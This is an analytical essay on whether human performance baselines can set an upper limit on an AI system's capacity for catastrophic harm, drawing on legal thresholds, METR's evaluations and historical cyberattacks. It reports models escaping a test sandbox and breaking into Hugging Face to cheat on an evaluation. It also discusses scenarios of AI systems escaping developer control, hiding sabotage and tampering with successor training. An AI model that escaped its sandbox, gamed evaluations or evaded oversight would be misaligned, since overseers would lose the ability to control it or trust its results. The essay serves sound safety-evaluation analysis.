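# Can human performance set an upper limit on an AI system's capacity for catastrophic harm?

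## Capability tests and the ways a human baseline is used

A human baseline is the measured performance of people, under stated conditions, on a task that an AI system also attempts. Developers and outside evaluators collect baselines because a score is hard to interpret without one. A score of 60% is impressive if specialists score 40% but poor if schoolchildren score 90%. In AI safety, some evaluators also draw a stronger conclusion from baselines. They argue that one person with a computer and an internet connection cannot cause a catastrophe, so an AI system that does no better than that person on tests cannot cause one either. Judging that inference requires knowing what the tests measure and how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

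### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do when testers give it clear instructions, suitable tools and enough time. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a system's full ability in this way.

In an invented example, chosen to be harmless, a public library wants to move 4,000 book records from an old spreadsheet into a new catalogue. The spreadsheet mixes three date formats, misspells some authors and lists some books twice. The testers give an AI system a computer that holds both files, let it write and run programs, and stop it after four hours. A program then compares the new catalogue with a correct one that the testers made by hand, and the run passes if at least 99% of the records match. After ten runs, the score might be six passes out of ten.

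A test of the system's tendencies would use the same library. The testers would assign the job as a librarian might, without trying to bring out the system's best performance, and watch what it does with the forty records it cannot read. It might report them, or it might delete them without saying so to make the totals agree. Passing the catalogue task does not show which it would do, because a system's ability does not determine how prone it is to such shortcuts.

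*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, covers tests of capability and tests of propensity in separate instalments. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, also treats them separately. One passage concerns AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could sabotage them. The evidence it lists that a developer might offer includes assessments showing that the developer's models lack the ability to carry out irreversible sabotage and, separately, evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage. Either would be a reason to expect no harm, but a finding about ability can stop holding when a model gets better tools, and one about propensity can fail in an unfamiliar situation.

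A test designed to measure a model's abilities sometimes also reveals its tendencies. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

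### How much harm counts as catastrophic

There is no agreed figure, and the ones in use lie far apart. The lowest comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) records. The statute covers frontier models, meaning broadly trained, general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Its text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws. A catastrophic risk, on that text, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes from a single incident:

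- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The incident must also involve at least one of three kinds of conduct by the model. It may give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user.

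The December 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act originally set a higher threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, which Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as the final version, in effect from January 1, 2027. New York and California now share one definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois also has a framework inspired by SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026).

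The companies set higher thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If "thousands" means at least two thousand, these thresholds are at least 40 times California's figure for people and at least 200 times its figure for money. The damage measures also differ slightly, since SB 53 counts property damage from one incident and OpenAI counts economic damage without that restriction. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so OpenAI's figures may change.

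Anthropic's current policy doesn't define catastrophic risk by a number. Its first policy, of September 2023, used a figure of thousands of deaths, which some writers still quote. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still listed as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). It uses "catastrophic risk" in what the company calls the plain meaning of the words, for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The closest it comes to a measure of scale is a footnote on novel chemical and biological weapons, which concerns events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. That pandemic caused about seven million recorded deaths, more than a hundred thousand times California's figure of 50.

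There are good reasons for some of this gap. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents, and a legislature can reasonably want reports of accidents far less severe than global upheaval. OpenAI writes that it deliberately set a high threshold so that the gravest risks get proportionate attention. Both companies address the statutory thresholds in separate documents. OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework, published on May 28 (OpenAI, 2026).

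An argument about what one person can do depends heavily on where the threshold for catastrophe is set. An incident that killed sixty people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but would fall far short of one under Anthropic's policy. The claim that nobody with a laptop could destabilise global systems is fairly modest, and an evaluator who has defended only that claim cannot rely on the much bolder one that nobody with a laptop could cause a billion dollars of damage.

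### Lower and upper bounds

A lower bound on a system's ability is a level it at least reaches, and an upper bound is a level it cannot exceed. One success is enough to establish a lower bound. If the system moves the library's catalogue correctly once, without help or cheating, it can do the task, even if it fails on later attempts.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, reports a success of this sort on a much more serious matter. OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack a range of well-defended systems without a human directing each step. Further tests could hardly overturn this finding, though they might show that Astra can do more.

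The proviso about cheating is a real one. A model that steals the answers to a test has not shown the skill that the test was meant to measure. (It may have shown another. The models that broke into Hugging Face spoiled their evaluation as a measurement and, in doing so, set a lower bound on their ability to break into things.)

A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one because the system might have done better under different conditions. The level a system reaches depends on the prompt, the tools, the time limit and the number of attempts. Its full ability is the highest level it would reach under any conditions that somebody could realistically arrange. A test measures the level under only one set of conditions, so its result sets only a lower bound on full ability. To get an upper bound, testers must also argue that their conditions were close to the best available.

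If the system fails all ten catalogue runs, the reason may be that the instructions never mentioned it could try its program on a small sample first. With that one line added, it might pass eight times in ten. The failures could also be due to chance. A system that succeeds one time in twenty will fail ten runs in a row about 60% of the time, and someone who can pay for a hundred runs will almost certainly see it succeed at least once.

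Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in an October 2024 entry on its policy page that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (taking the best of several answers) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason step by step). The company thought it unlikely that these tests had substantially underestimated capabilities. In February 2026, it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

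An inability argument holds that a system is safe because it is unable to cause the harm, so it needs an upper bound on the system's capabilities. Anthropic's policy allows a developer's case to "rely heavily on capability limitations" where sabotage by an AI system has only just become plausible. The first claim about misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills for doing harm unnoticed. The first limitation the company lists is that those capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

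### Milestone, comparison and ceiling

To set a human baseline, testers give the same task to a reference person, meaning the person or group they compare the AI system with. Suppose they hire ten professional database administrators for the library task. Each works as an unaided person, alone for up to four hours with a computer and internet access but no AI help. Six of the ten pass, and the AI system also passed six of its ten runs in the original test. This tie supports different conclusions depending on which of three ways the baseline is used.

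A human baseline is most familiar as a milestone, used to show that an AI has reached human level. The tie supports a narrow claim of this kind, that the system has matched professionals at moving this catalogue within four hours. Even that claim is uncertain because the sample is small, and six passes in ten are compatible with a true pass rate from about 26% to 88%. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in 2025 that leading models had surpassed expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. Anthropic also words one of its thresholds as a milestone. It will treat AI research as automated if its models could fully substitute for its entire research and engineering staff at costs within a factor of five.

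A baseline can also represent what people can do already, so that evaluators can measure what AI adds. They call this difference uplift and test for it by giving some people AI help and others none. The test that ended in a six-all tie did not measure uplift, because nobody in it worked with the system. With AI help, a librarian who cannot program might go from no chance of success to a good one, while a professional might only finish sooner. CSIS compares this to a ladder on which a novice, an expert and a state programme start with different rungs already in place, so the same model helps each of them by a different amount.

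These comparisons depend on what the model is compared with. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers whether a well-resourced team with the model could do what would "otherwise" require recruiting a rare specialist. A footnote gives, as an example of "otherwise", a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a comparison, since it excludes information from a model if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from a source other than such a model.

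The remaining use is as a ceiling. The ceiling argument is that a system no better than the reference person on tests can do no more harm than that person could. In the example, this would mean that the system can do no more cataloguing than one administrator. The tie does not support this. If a run takes twenty minutes and costs a few dollars, a library association could put every branch in the country through the system over a weekend, repeating the failed runs. The milestone claim would still be true, but no single administrator could keep up.

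A worse score would not establish a ceiling on what the system could do. If the system passed only one run in ten, against the administrators' six, it would miss the milestone, but the comparison would remain as open as before. A librarian who could never have written the conversion program might still take a nearly working one from the system and get a colleague to repair it. The one pass is only a lower bound, measured under one set of conditions, even though the administrators' large lead may lead someone to infer a ceiling. That inference also requires assuming that better elicitation would not close the gap and that many cheap attempts would not make up for it. The ten runs provide no evidence for either assumption.

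## The argument that human performance sets a ceiling on harm

In the catalogue example, the system scored worse than the administrators, but this did not limit what it could do. An evaluator needs further premises to infer a limit from a score, and evaluators seldom write them all down. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that developers of current systems largely rely on inability arguments, some of them only implicit. The version of the argument below is a reconstruction, because each published version contains only part of it.

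1. The reference person, alone with a computer and internet access, cannot cause a catastrophe.
2. The AI system does no better than that person on any task in the tests.
3. The tests cover every ability that matters for causing harm.
4. The system as people use it has no advantage that one person lacks, such as numbers or speed.

Therefore the system cannot cause a catastrophe.

To see why the conclusion follows, suppose the system could carry out a plan that ends in catastrophe. The tests measure every ability the plan requires, the person has each one to at least the same degree as the system, and the system has no other advantage. So the person could carry out the same plan, which contradicts the premise that the person cannot cause a catastrophe.

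### The formal version

Suppose the tests consist of n tasks. Write a₁, …, aₙ for the system's scores and p₁, …, pₙ for the person's. Let H be the greatest harm that an agent with a given set of scores could do if it tried, and let C be the smallest amount of harm that counts as a catastrophe. The argument then runs as follows:

- aᵢ ≤ pᵢ for every task i (premise 2).
- H depends only on the scores (premise 3), and the same H applies to the person and the system (premise 4).
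- H never falls when a score rises.
- Hence H(a) ≤ H(p).
- H(p) < C (premise 1), and so H(a) < C.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the assumptions. The assumption that H never falls is new, but it is close to true by definition, because H is the most harm an agent could do. A skilled system might avoid a misunderstanding that would lead a clumsy one to wipe a library's records, but it could still wipe them on purpose.

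The argument depends more on the two premises behind its second line. If harm also depends on an untested ability, the system may have more of that ability than the person, so equal scores would no longer mean equal harm. If harm depends on how many copies of the system are running, a thousand copies are comparable to a thousand workers with the person's scores, rather than to one person.

The argument uses the premise that the person is harmless only in its last step. Without that premise, it still follows that the system can do no more harm than the person, but this limit allows for mass murder if the person is capable of it.

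The word "every" in the first line means that the system must score no higher than the person on each skill. Suppose the person scores 0.8 on programming and 0.6 on planning. A system with 0.7 and 0.6 falls under the ceiling. A system with 0.9 and 0.2 does not, even though its average is lower than the person's, because some harmful plan might need a lot of programming skill and very little planning. The argument doesn't show whether this second system is dangerous.

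### Choosing the reference person

If the reference person is a novice, it is easy to believe that the person could not cause a catastrophe, but hard to believe that a modern AI system does no better. If the reference person is the world's best expert, it is easy to believe that the system does no better, but hard to believe that the expert could not cause a catastrophe.

Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, grade attackers into tiers, from novices without technical skills up to well-resourced states. In their worked example, a "technical non-expert" wants to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the system cannot raise this person to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The case rests on the measurable claim that the system did not score higher than the apprentice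 on a set of tasks. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to know how people at each tier would score using only internet search, so the apprentice is an unaided person in the sense used here. They use the apprentice's score to mark where the system would start to make a weaker attacker noticeably stronger, and do not argue that an apprentice is harmless. Their argument therefore uses premise 2 without premise 1, and it supports a claim about added risk from cyberattacks, not about catastrophe in general.

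An evaluator has to choose a reference person who makes both premises true. Suppose people could be ranked from least to most able. Premise 1 then holds for everyone up to the most able person who could not cause a catastrophe alone, and premise 2 holds for everyone at or above the system's level. A suitable reference person therefore exists only if the system's level is no higher than that of the most able person who satisfies premise 1. The evaluator's best choice is the person just above the system, because premise 1 is harder to defend for anyone more able.

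Judging whether that person could cause a catastrophe requires a threshold for catastrophe and evidence about what individuals have done. The next section examines that evidence.

How the system compares with people is easier to measure, and it keeps changing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), retelling an article in MIT Technology Review, describes an exercise in which models designed new tests for AI systems. Staff at METR, the nonprofit evaluator that ran the exercise, found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical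 arguments. A professional programmer is therefore too weak a reference person for coding, but strong enough for judging philosophical arguments.

This unevenness breaks the picture of a single line. The invented scores below, out of 100, show how.

| | Programming | Biology | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 90 | 20 | 40 |
| Biologist | 30 | 90 | 40 |
| Diplomat | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| AI system | 85 | 80 | 30 |

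The system is worse than the best person in every column, yet none of the three people can serve as its ceiling. It beats the programmer at biology, the biologist at programming, and the diplomat at both. A composite person who scores 90 on everything would do at least as well as the system on every task, but premise 1 would then be about someone who doesn't exist. Even a perfect record of harmlessness among real programmers, biologists and diplomats would be weak evidence about a person with all three skills. Using the three as a team doesn't help either, because a team may be able to do things that none of its members could do alone.

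A suitable person is easy to find for weak systems. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and almost any literate adult with a computer could serve as its ceiling. Probably no such person exists for the strongest models of late 2026. A novice is far too weak, and a professional is too weak at coding. OpenAI found that Astra can work out attacks on well-defended systems by itself, so its ceiling would have to be one of the few people who can do the same, and they are the hardest people to assume harmless.

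### METR's task bounty

The nearest published version of the argument is in METR's *Bounty*, which offered money in late 2023 for tasks to test AI agents. These are systems that carry out a job by themselves using tools such as a command line. The tasks were to cover a wide range of difficulty. An agent that succeeded at most of them would seem "really quite likely to pose a catastrophic risk", and one that made very little progress on any of them would seem very unlikely to pose one.

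METR wanted the tasks, taken together, to measure a general ability to get things done in the world. It welcomed information about particular threats, such as cybercrime or an AI system improving itself. It put general ability first because some agents might manage a wide variety of multi-day, expert-level projects in software, security, research and business. Ruling out specific threat scenarios one at a time would hardly show that such an agent was safe, since it might find another that the evaluator had not ruled out.

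The rest of METR's specification is meant to make an agent's failure informative. METR wanted difficulty to rise evenly, so that testers could extrapolate from gradual gains. It also wanted agents to get stuck in different ways on different tasks. If every task required web browsing, an agent that browsed badly would fail them all, and one small fix could then raise its score sharply. METR preferred natural work to elaborate plots, with the difficulty coming from things like messy data and unhelpful search results. Its example of what to avoid was a task in which an agent has to blackmail someone to escape.

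The scheme measured a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person. An ideal task would take a professional earning about $200,000 a year in the San Francisco Bay Area at least six hours, and some tasks would take more than twenty. For programming tasks, METR had in mind a decent engineer who knew the language but had never seen the code.

METR's argument requires the system to fail more than the ceiling argument does. Suppose professionals complete 90% of the tasks and an agent completes 40%. The agent satisfies premise 2, but 40% is more than very little progress, so METR's reassurance doesn't apply. METR's argument includes what Clymer and colleagues call a margin of safety, a gap between what the system can do and what would be dangerous. The ceiling argument allows the system to perform as well as the person.

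At the top of the scale the two views conflict. Professionals can do these tasks, since difficulty is measured by how long professionals take, and few people think that a typical software engineer is likely to cause a catastrophe. Yet METR thought that an agent with the same successes probably would pose a catastrophic risk. Breadth may explain part of the difference, because few engineers could do well in every field on METR's list. The rest has to come from something the scores leave out, such as the ability to run many copies. METR's scheme therefore supports inferring that an agent is safe if it fails nearly all the tasks, but not if it performs as well as a human.

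METR was also cautious about which failures it treated as reassuring. When a commenter on the announcement proposed having a language model steer a simulated robot to fetch coffee, Beth Barnes of METR replied that such a task doesn't play to the strengths of language models, so failing it is "not that good evidence" that a model is harmless. METR's *Desiderata*, a later guide for people writing tasks, said that a task should ideally be either scary if an agent succeeds or comforting if it fails. By then the preferred task length had narrowed to between six and eight hours. The guide also warned that METR was unlikely to accept persuasion tasks, which it considered relevant to many threats but very difficult to evaluate objectively. That policy is sensible for building reliable tests, but it leaves a known gap in premise 3. METR has since paused the bounty indefinitely.

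Two years after the announcement, METR used a related argument in evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled human that long. METR then projected how far OpenAI's models might get in the next six months. Its worst case for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and it believed that most reasonable projections would stay under 20 hours. METR judged that level too low for either danger it was considering: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or "rogue replication", in which a system gets and keeps the resources to run independently of people.

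METR treated these test results as a rough upper bound on real-world ability because earlier agents could solve hour-long programming problems but made disastrous errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. This is a fair reason to expect tests to overstate a system's ability, though it comes from watching particular agents and might not hold for later ones. The assessment also relied on statements from OpenAI that METR had not independently verified, and it left out misuse and persuasion.

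The tests soon could no longer support this kind of bound. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so an evaluator could not use the result to show that the model was below 20 hours. According to Kinniment and colleagues, public models had reached up to 27 hours by November on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These results remove that reassurance but do not establish a danger, because METR had said only that systems below 20 hours were too weak, not that systems above 20 hours were strong enough. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed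 their early warning threshold.

### What speaks for the argument

Despite these problems, the argument has practical attractions, including cost. According to the *Introduction* to METR's task guide, a good task earned its writer $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete it. At that rate, a hundred seven-hour tasks would cost $210,000, plus the wages of the people who set the baseline. Evaluators can then reuse the tasks for every later model. By contrast, measuring uplift requires new participants, and Goemans and colleagues describe such experiments as expensive and methodologically challenging.

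The saving shrinks as systems improve, because testing them requires longer tasks. At METR's old rate, one 27-hour task would cost $8,100 before anyone attempted it. Cotra notes that METR's collection has fewer very long tasks, and that their human completion times are more often guesses than measurements.

Outsiders with access to the tasks can also check the argument by running the tasks again. One task on which the system reliably beats the person is enough to refute premise 2. There is no equally simple way to test a claim that a system is well-intentioned. The choice of tasks is more open to bias. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may favour tasks on which the system does badly, and they suggest that outsiders validate the selection.

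The most distinctive attraction of the ceiling argument is that nobody has to list every possible attack. In the standard inability argument that Clymer and colleagues describe, a red team takes the attacker's side and looks for ways to cause a catastrophe. The team designs a safe substitute task for each strategy it finds, and testers try to show that the system fails these tasks even after further training on them. Clymer and colleagues rate such tests as practical and potentially strong evidence, but accept that red teams will inevitably miss some threats. The ceiling argument avoids this problem because the reference person could have used any strategy the system might use, including one that no red team has imagined.

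That advantage depends on a complete list of abilities instead of a complete list of attacks. This may well be a good trade, because a few abilities, such as programming and planning, are used in a great many attacks. But the list would have to include the ability to think of attacks. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that an AI system acting by itself may notice routes to harm that people do not, and may exploit them in "inhuman ways" that require no competence at the tasks the testers chose. They see no clear way to justify the assumption that failing the tests rules out such harm.

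They consider the assumption easier to defend for misuse, because the evaluators then only have to understand the threats as well as human attackers do. Even that takes considerable expertise. Goemans and colleagues confine their template to cyberattacks and ask for evidence that the chosen tasks resemble real ones, but they still assume without evidence that they have identified every relevant aspect of those tasks. Someone using the ceiling argument to rule out catastrophe altogether would have to make a similar assumption about every field in which a system could do harm.

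## How much harm one person with a computer can do

The first premise of the ceiling argument is that the reference person cannot cause a catastrophe alone. The history of computer attacks provides some evidence on this. Individuals or very small groups with ordinary equipment caused three of the best-known incidents. A fourth, by a Russian military intelligence unit, gives an idea of what a state's resources add.

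### Four attacks

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) onto the early internet. He worked alone, with a student's access to university computers. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction, he wanted to show how weak network security was, and the worm spread much faster than he had expected. The usual count is 6,000 infected machines, but Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, recalled that this number came from someone's guess that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected a tenth of them. The cost is also uncertain. The US General Accounting Office estimated it at $100,000 to $10 million, while a trade group for antivirus firms claimed $96 million.

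The ILOVEYOU worm spread from the Philippines in May 2000. Nearly twenty years later, Onel de Guzman, a former computing student in Manila, admitted that he had written it. He told the journalist Geoff White that he had wanted other people's passwords so that he could get online without paying. He needed little more than a home computer. Computer Economics, a research firm, put the worldwide cost at $8.75 billion, and other estimates range from $5.5 billion to $15 billion. Much of the total is lost working time and cleanup labour, which are hard to count. In 2004 the US Congressional Research Service called the method behind this kind of estimate basically anecdotal.

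In 2016, three Americans aged about twenty, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, built Mirai, a network of hijacked home cameras, routers and similar devices that could flood a website with traffic. They used it partly to gain an advantage over competitors in hosting servers for the game Minecraft. Manos Antonakakis and colleagues counted about 600,000 devices in the network at its peak. Jha then published the code, and in October other people used it to attack Dyn, a company that many large websites relied on, which made Twitter, Netflix and other sites hard to reach for much of a day.

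Nobody has produced an accepted estimate of Mirai's total cost, and the partial figures measure different things. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that one attack, on the journalist Brian Krebs's website, cost the owners of the infected devices about $324,000. A court ordered Jha to pay Rutgers University $8.6 million, but that was for a series of attacks that began before Mirai existed.

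NotPetya hit Ukraine in June 2017 and spread to companies around the world. US prosecutors later charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this and other attacks. Their unit had salaried staff, safety from arrest at home, and a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. Part of that estimate has firmer support than any damage estimate for ILOVEYOU, because Merck, FedEx and Maersk reported combined losses of roughly $1.5 billion.

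On these figures, de Guzman, who wanted free internet access, did about as much damage as a military unit. The comparison is rough, since NotPetya destroyed data on a large scale while ILOVEYOU mostly wasted people's time. Still, it suggests that damage depends on how exposed the victims are as well as on the attacker's skill and money. De Guzman's program would barely spread today, but someone with his skills might do more damage with a different one, because hospitals, ports and banks rely on networks far more than they did in 2000. Evaluators therefore have to recheck premise 1 as the world changes, even if people's abilities stay the same.

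### Comparing the damage with the thresholds

None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone, so the comparison depends on financial damage. The Computer Economics figure for ILOVEYOU would have to be almost nine times too high for the true cost to fall below California's threshold of $1 billion in property damage. The worm might still stay under the threshold on a strict reading that doesn't count lost working hours as property damage. But that reading would be a poor basis for a safety case, because de Guzman came close to causing a catastrophe, or did cause one, without meaning to.

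None of these cases reaches OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. Even the $15 billion figure is less than a tenth of $200 billion, and adjusting for inflation would only roughly double it. The cases fall even further short of the global destabilisation in Anthropic's policy. So premise 1 fails or nearly fails under California's threshold, but these cases don't contradict it under the companies' thresholds.

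These cases don't support premise 1, because each attack sets only a lower bound on what people can do, and the premise needs an upper bound. None of the individuals was trying to cause a catastrophe. Morris wanted to make a point about security, de Guzman wanted passwords, and Jha and his friends wanted customers. Most of the damage was a side effect, so it is poor evidence of what equally skilled people could do on purpose.

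### Unable, or not trying

*How dangerous is human-level AI?*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, considers why no human has ever taken over the world. It divides the reasons into "They don't want to" and "They can't". The first group includes people's values (most want others to have a say), the exhausting effort, and the risk of prison, death or being hated for life. The second includes a lack of skill or starting resources, the chance of dying in a car accident before finishing, and competition from others seeking an advantage.

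The same division applies to causing a catastrophe, though that is a much smaller project than taking over the world. Few people want to kill thousands of strangers. Punishment and their own fear can deter those who do, and they often have to work alone because anyone they confide in might report them. Only the reasons under "They can't" support premise 1, because if people could cause a catastrophe but chose not to, a system with the same skills and none of the restraint might cause one.

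Some of the restraints might carry over to AI. According to the essay, there is no particular reason for an AI system to find ambition exhausting, but a system might judge the risks too great and settle for a modest goal. The essay also notes that deleting a system's files is easier than killing a person, at least until the system can copy itself. It concludes that a human-level system could be more or less dangerous than an individual human, depending on the circumstances.

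The absence of catastrophes tells us little by itself, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that no lone person with a computer has caused a catastrophe in thirty years. Here are two hypothetical explanations.

| | Serious attempts | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability, many attempts | 1,000 | 0.1% | 37% |
| Higher ability, almost no attempts | 2 | 40% | 36% |

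The record fits both cases about equally well, although an attempt is 400 times as likely to succeed in the second. The difference would become apparent if more people, or AI systems of equal ability, began to try. Ten further attempts would have a 1% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in the first case and a 99% chance in the second.

If N people have tried and each had an independent chance q of succeeding, the chance that all of them failed is (1 − q)^N. After a thousand failures, an observer can be 95% confident that q is below 0.3%, but after two failures, the limit is 78%. Nobody knows what N is, because the police stop some people early and others give up without telling anyone.

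Some evidence suggests that one person with a computer has little ability to cause mass death. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained chemists and a great deal of money, wanted to cause mass death, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed fourteen people. It injured many more, but the death toll was far lower than the group's resources might have suggested. A person alone with a laptop has far fewer resources. However, this is only one case, and the cult used chemistry rather than computers.

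Luck also matters. A commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* suggested that someone seeking to rule the world may face no single insuperable obstacle, only a thousand small ones that each have a 1% chance of stopping the attempt. If we built a thousand human-level AIs with that ambition, the commenter added, maybe one would succeed. At those odds, the chance of getting past every obstacle is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000, so a thousand independent attempts would have only about a 4% chance of producing a success. An even chance would take about 16,000 attempts. But the commenter is right that the failure of every individual so far doesn't prove that no individual could succeed, since a long series of small risks could be enough to explain it.

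### Software without a body

Even if an able person could cause a catastrophe, an equally able AI system might be in a worse position to do so. Commenters on LessWrong debated this under Lukas Gloor's post *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* (2024). One thought that software slightly smarter than humans would more likely than not be relatively safe at first, because it would have no body or legal rights and people could unplug it if it went rogue. People could therefore test it extensively without worrying too much that it would strike back. The commenter expected this protection to last until capable robots were in mass production, at least a few years later.

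Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, questioned why robots should matter. He argued that an AI system that can convince people to do things can already have very large effects, and might run a company the size of a country.

The first commenter agreed that the effects could be large but denied that there was a serious risk of catastrophe, at least of the kind that threatens humanity's existence. Even if such a system could convince someone to create a virus, a rational system would have little reason to do it, because the virus probably wouldn't kill everyone, the system would need people to maintain its power supply and hardware, and it would lose any physical fight if they caught it.

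Much of this is about what the system would choose to do, but an inability argument has to show what it could not do. Self-restraint might be reassuring in a system known to be rational and to want to survive. It offers no protection if the system is following a malicious person's orders, and another commenter in the thread named weaponisation as the biggest danger. The first commenter's sense of "safe" also allowed for "localized disasters" when a large automated project goes wrong, and some of those could easily exceed California's threshold.

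Habryka also doubted that AI systems would depend on people for long. He wrote that keeping one or two data centres running is not that complicated. He quoted the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had argued that solar panels would outlast their owners and that AI systems would need only one working site to rebuild from.

Habryka then guessed that a motivated team of people could design a virus that would kill at least 90% of humanity, though he thought 99% was probably out of reach until robotics was solved. He declined to explain how because he thought discussing it in public could be harmful. A user called O O replied that governments would rush vaccines into use, that other AI systems would be keeping watch, and that a failed attempt would mean the end of the system behind it. Neither offered evidence that could settle the question. Even if Habryka's guess is right, it is about a team, so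 it does not show what one person with a laptop could do.

A longer reply set mass death aside and argued only that such systems could gain substantial power without robots. A system might escape from the company running it and build up money and allies elsewhere, or it might stay inside the company, unmonitored, and interfere with the training of its successor. The writer granted that serious countermeasures could make either difficult, but was less sure that companies would adopt them. Both scenarios weaken the point about unplugging, since people can only unplug a system if they know what it is doing and where it is running. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without bodies or legal rights.

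The lack of a body also matters less to the ceiling argument than it first seems, because the argument compares the system with somebody who acts through a computer. De Guzman needed his body only to type, and having one meant that the police could arrest him. Legal rights give the human a clearer advantage, since a person can open a bank account or sign a lease in their own name.

The opposite view is that one smart person with an internet connection can already do a great deal, because the connection gives them access to factories, couriers and people who work for pay. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, describes a future AI system with the same interfaces as a human working virtually. It could use them to order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, among other things.

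Bitcoin shows how much one person with a computer can do. Somebody, or possibly a small group, using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design in 2008, launched the currency in January 2009 and later disappeared. Early collaborators knew Nakamoto only through the internet. By 2021, all bitcoins together were worth more than a trillion dollars.

Bitcoin's growth doesn't show that one person could do a trillion dollars of damage, because it depended on many people who put in their own money and computers when they thought they would gain from it. Someone planning mass harm can't advertise for help so openly and has to expect the victims to fight back. But breaking something usually takes less work than building it. ILOVEYOU, for example, was a short program, and its author didn't have to persuade anyone that it was a good idea.

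### Extinction as the threshold

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, examined the most extreme threshold, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. That fits the ceiling argument well, since the argument also concerns ability.

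They considered three threats and reached a different verdict on each:

- **Nuclear war** would probably not cause extinction, even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. There are too few to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the ash would fall short of what the meteor that killed the dinosaurs produced.
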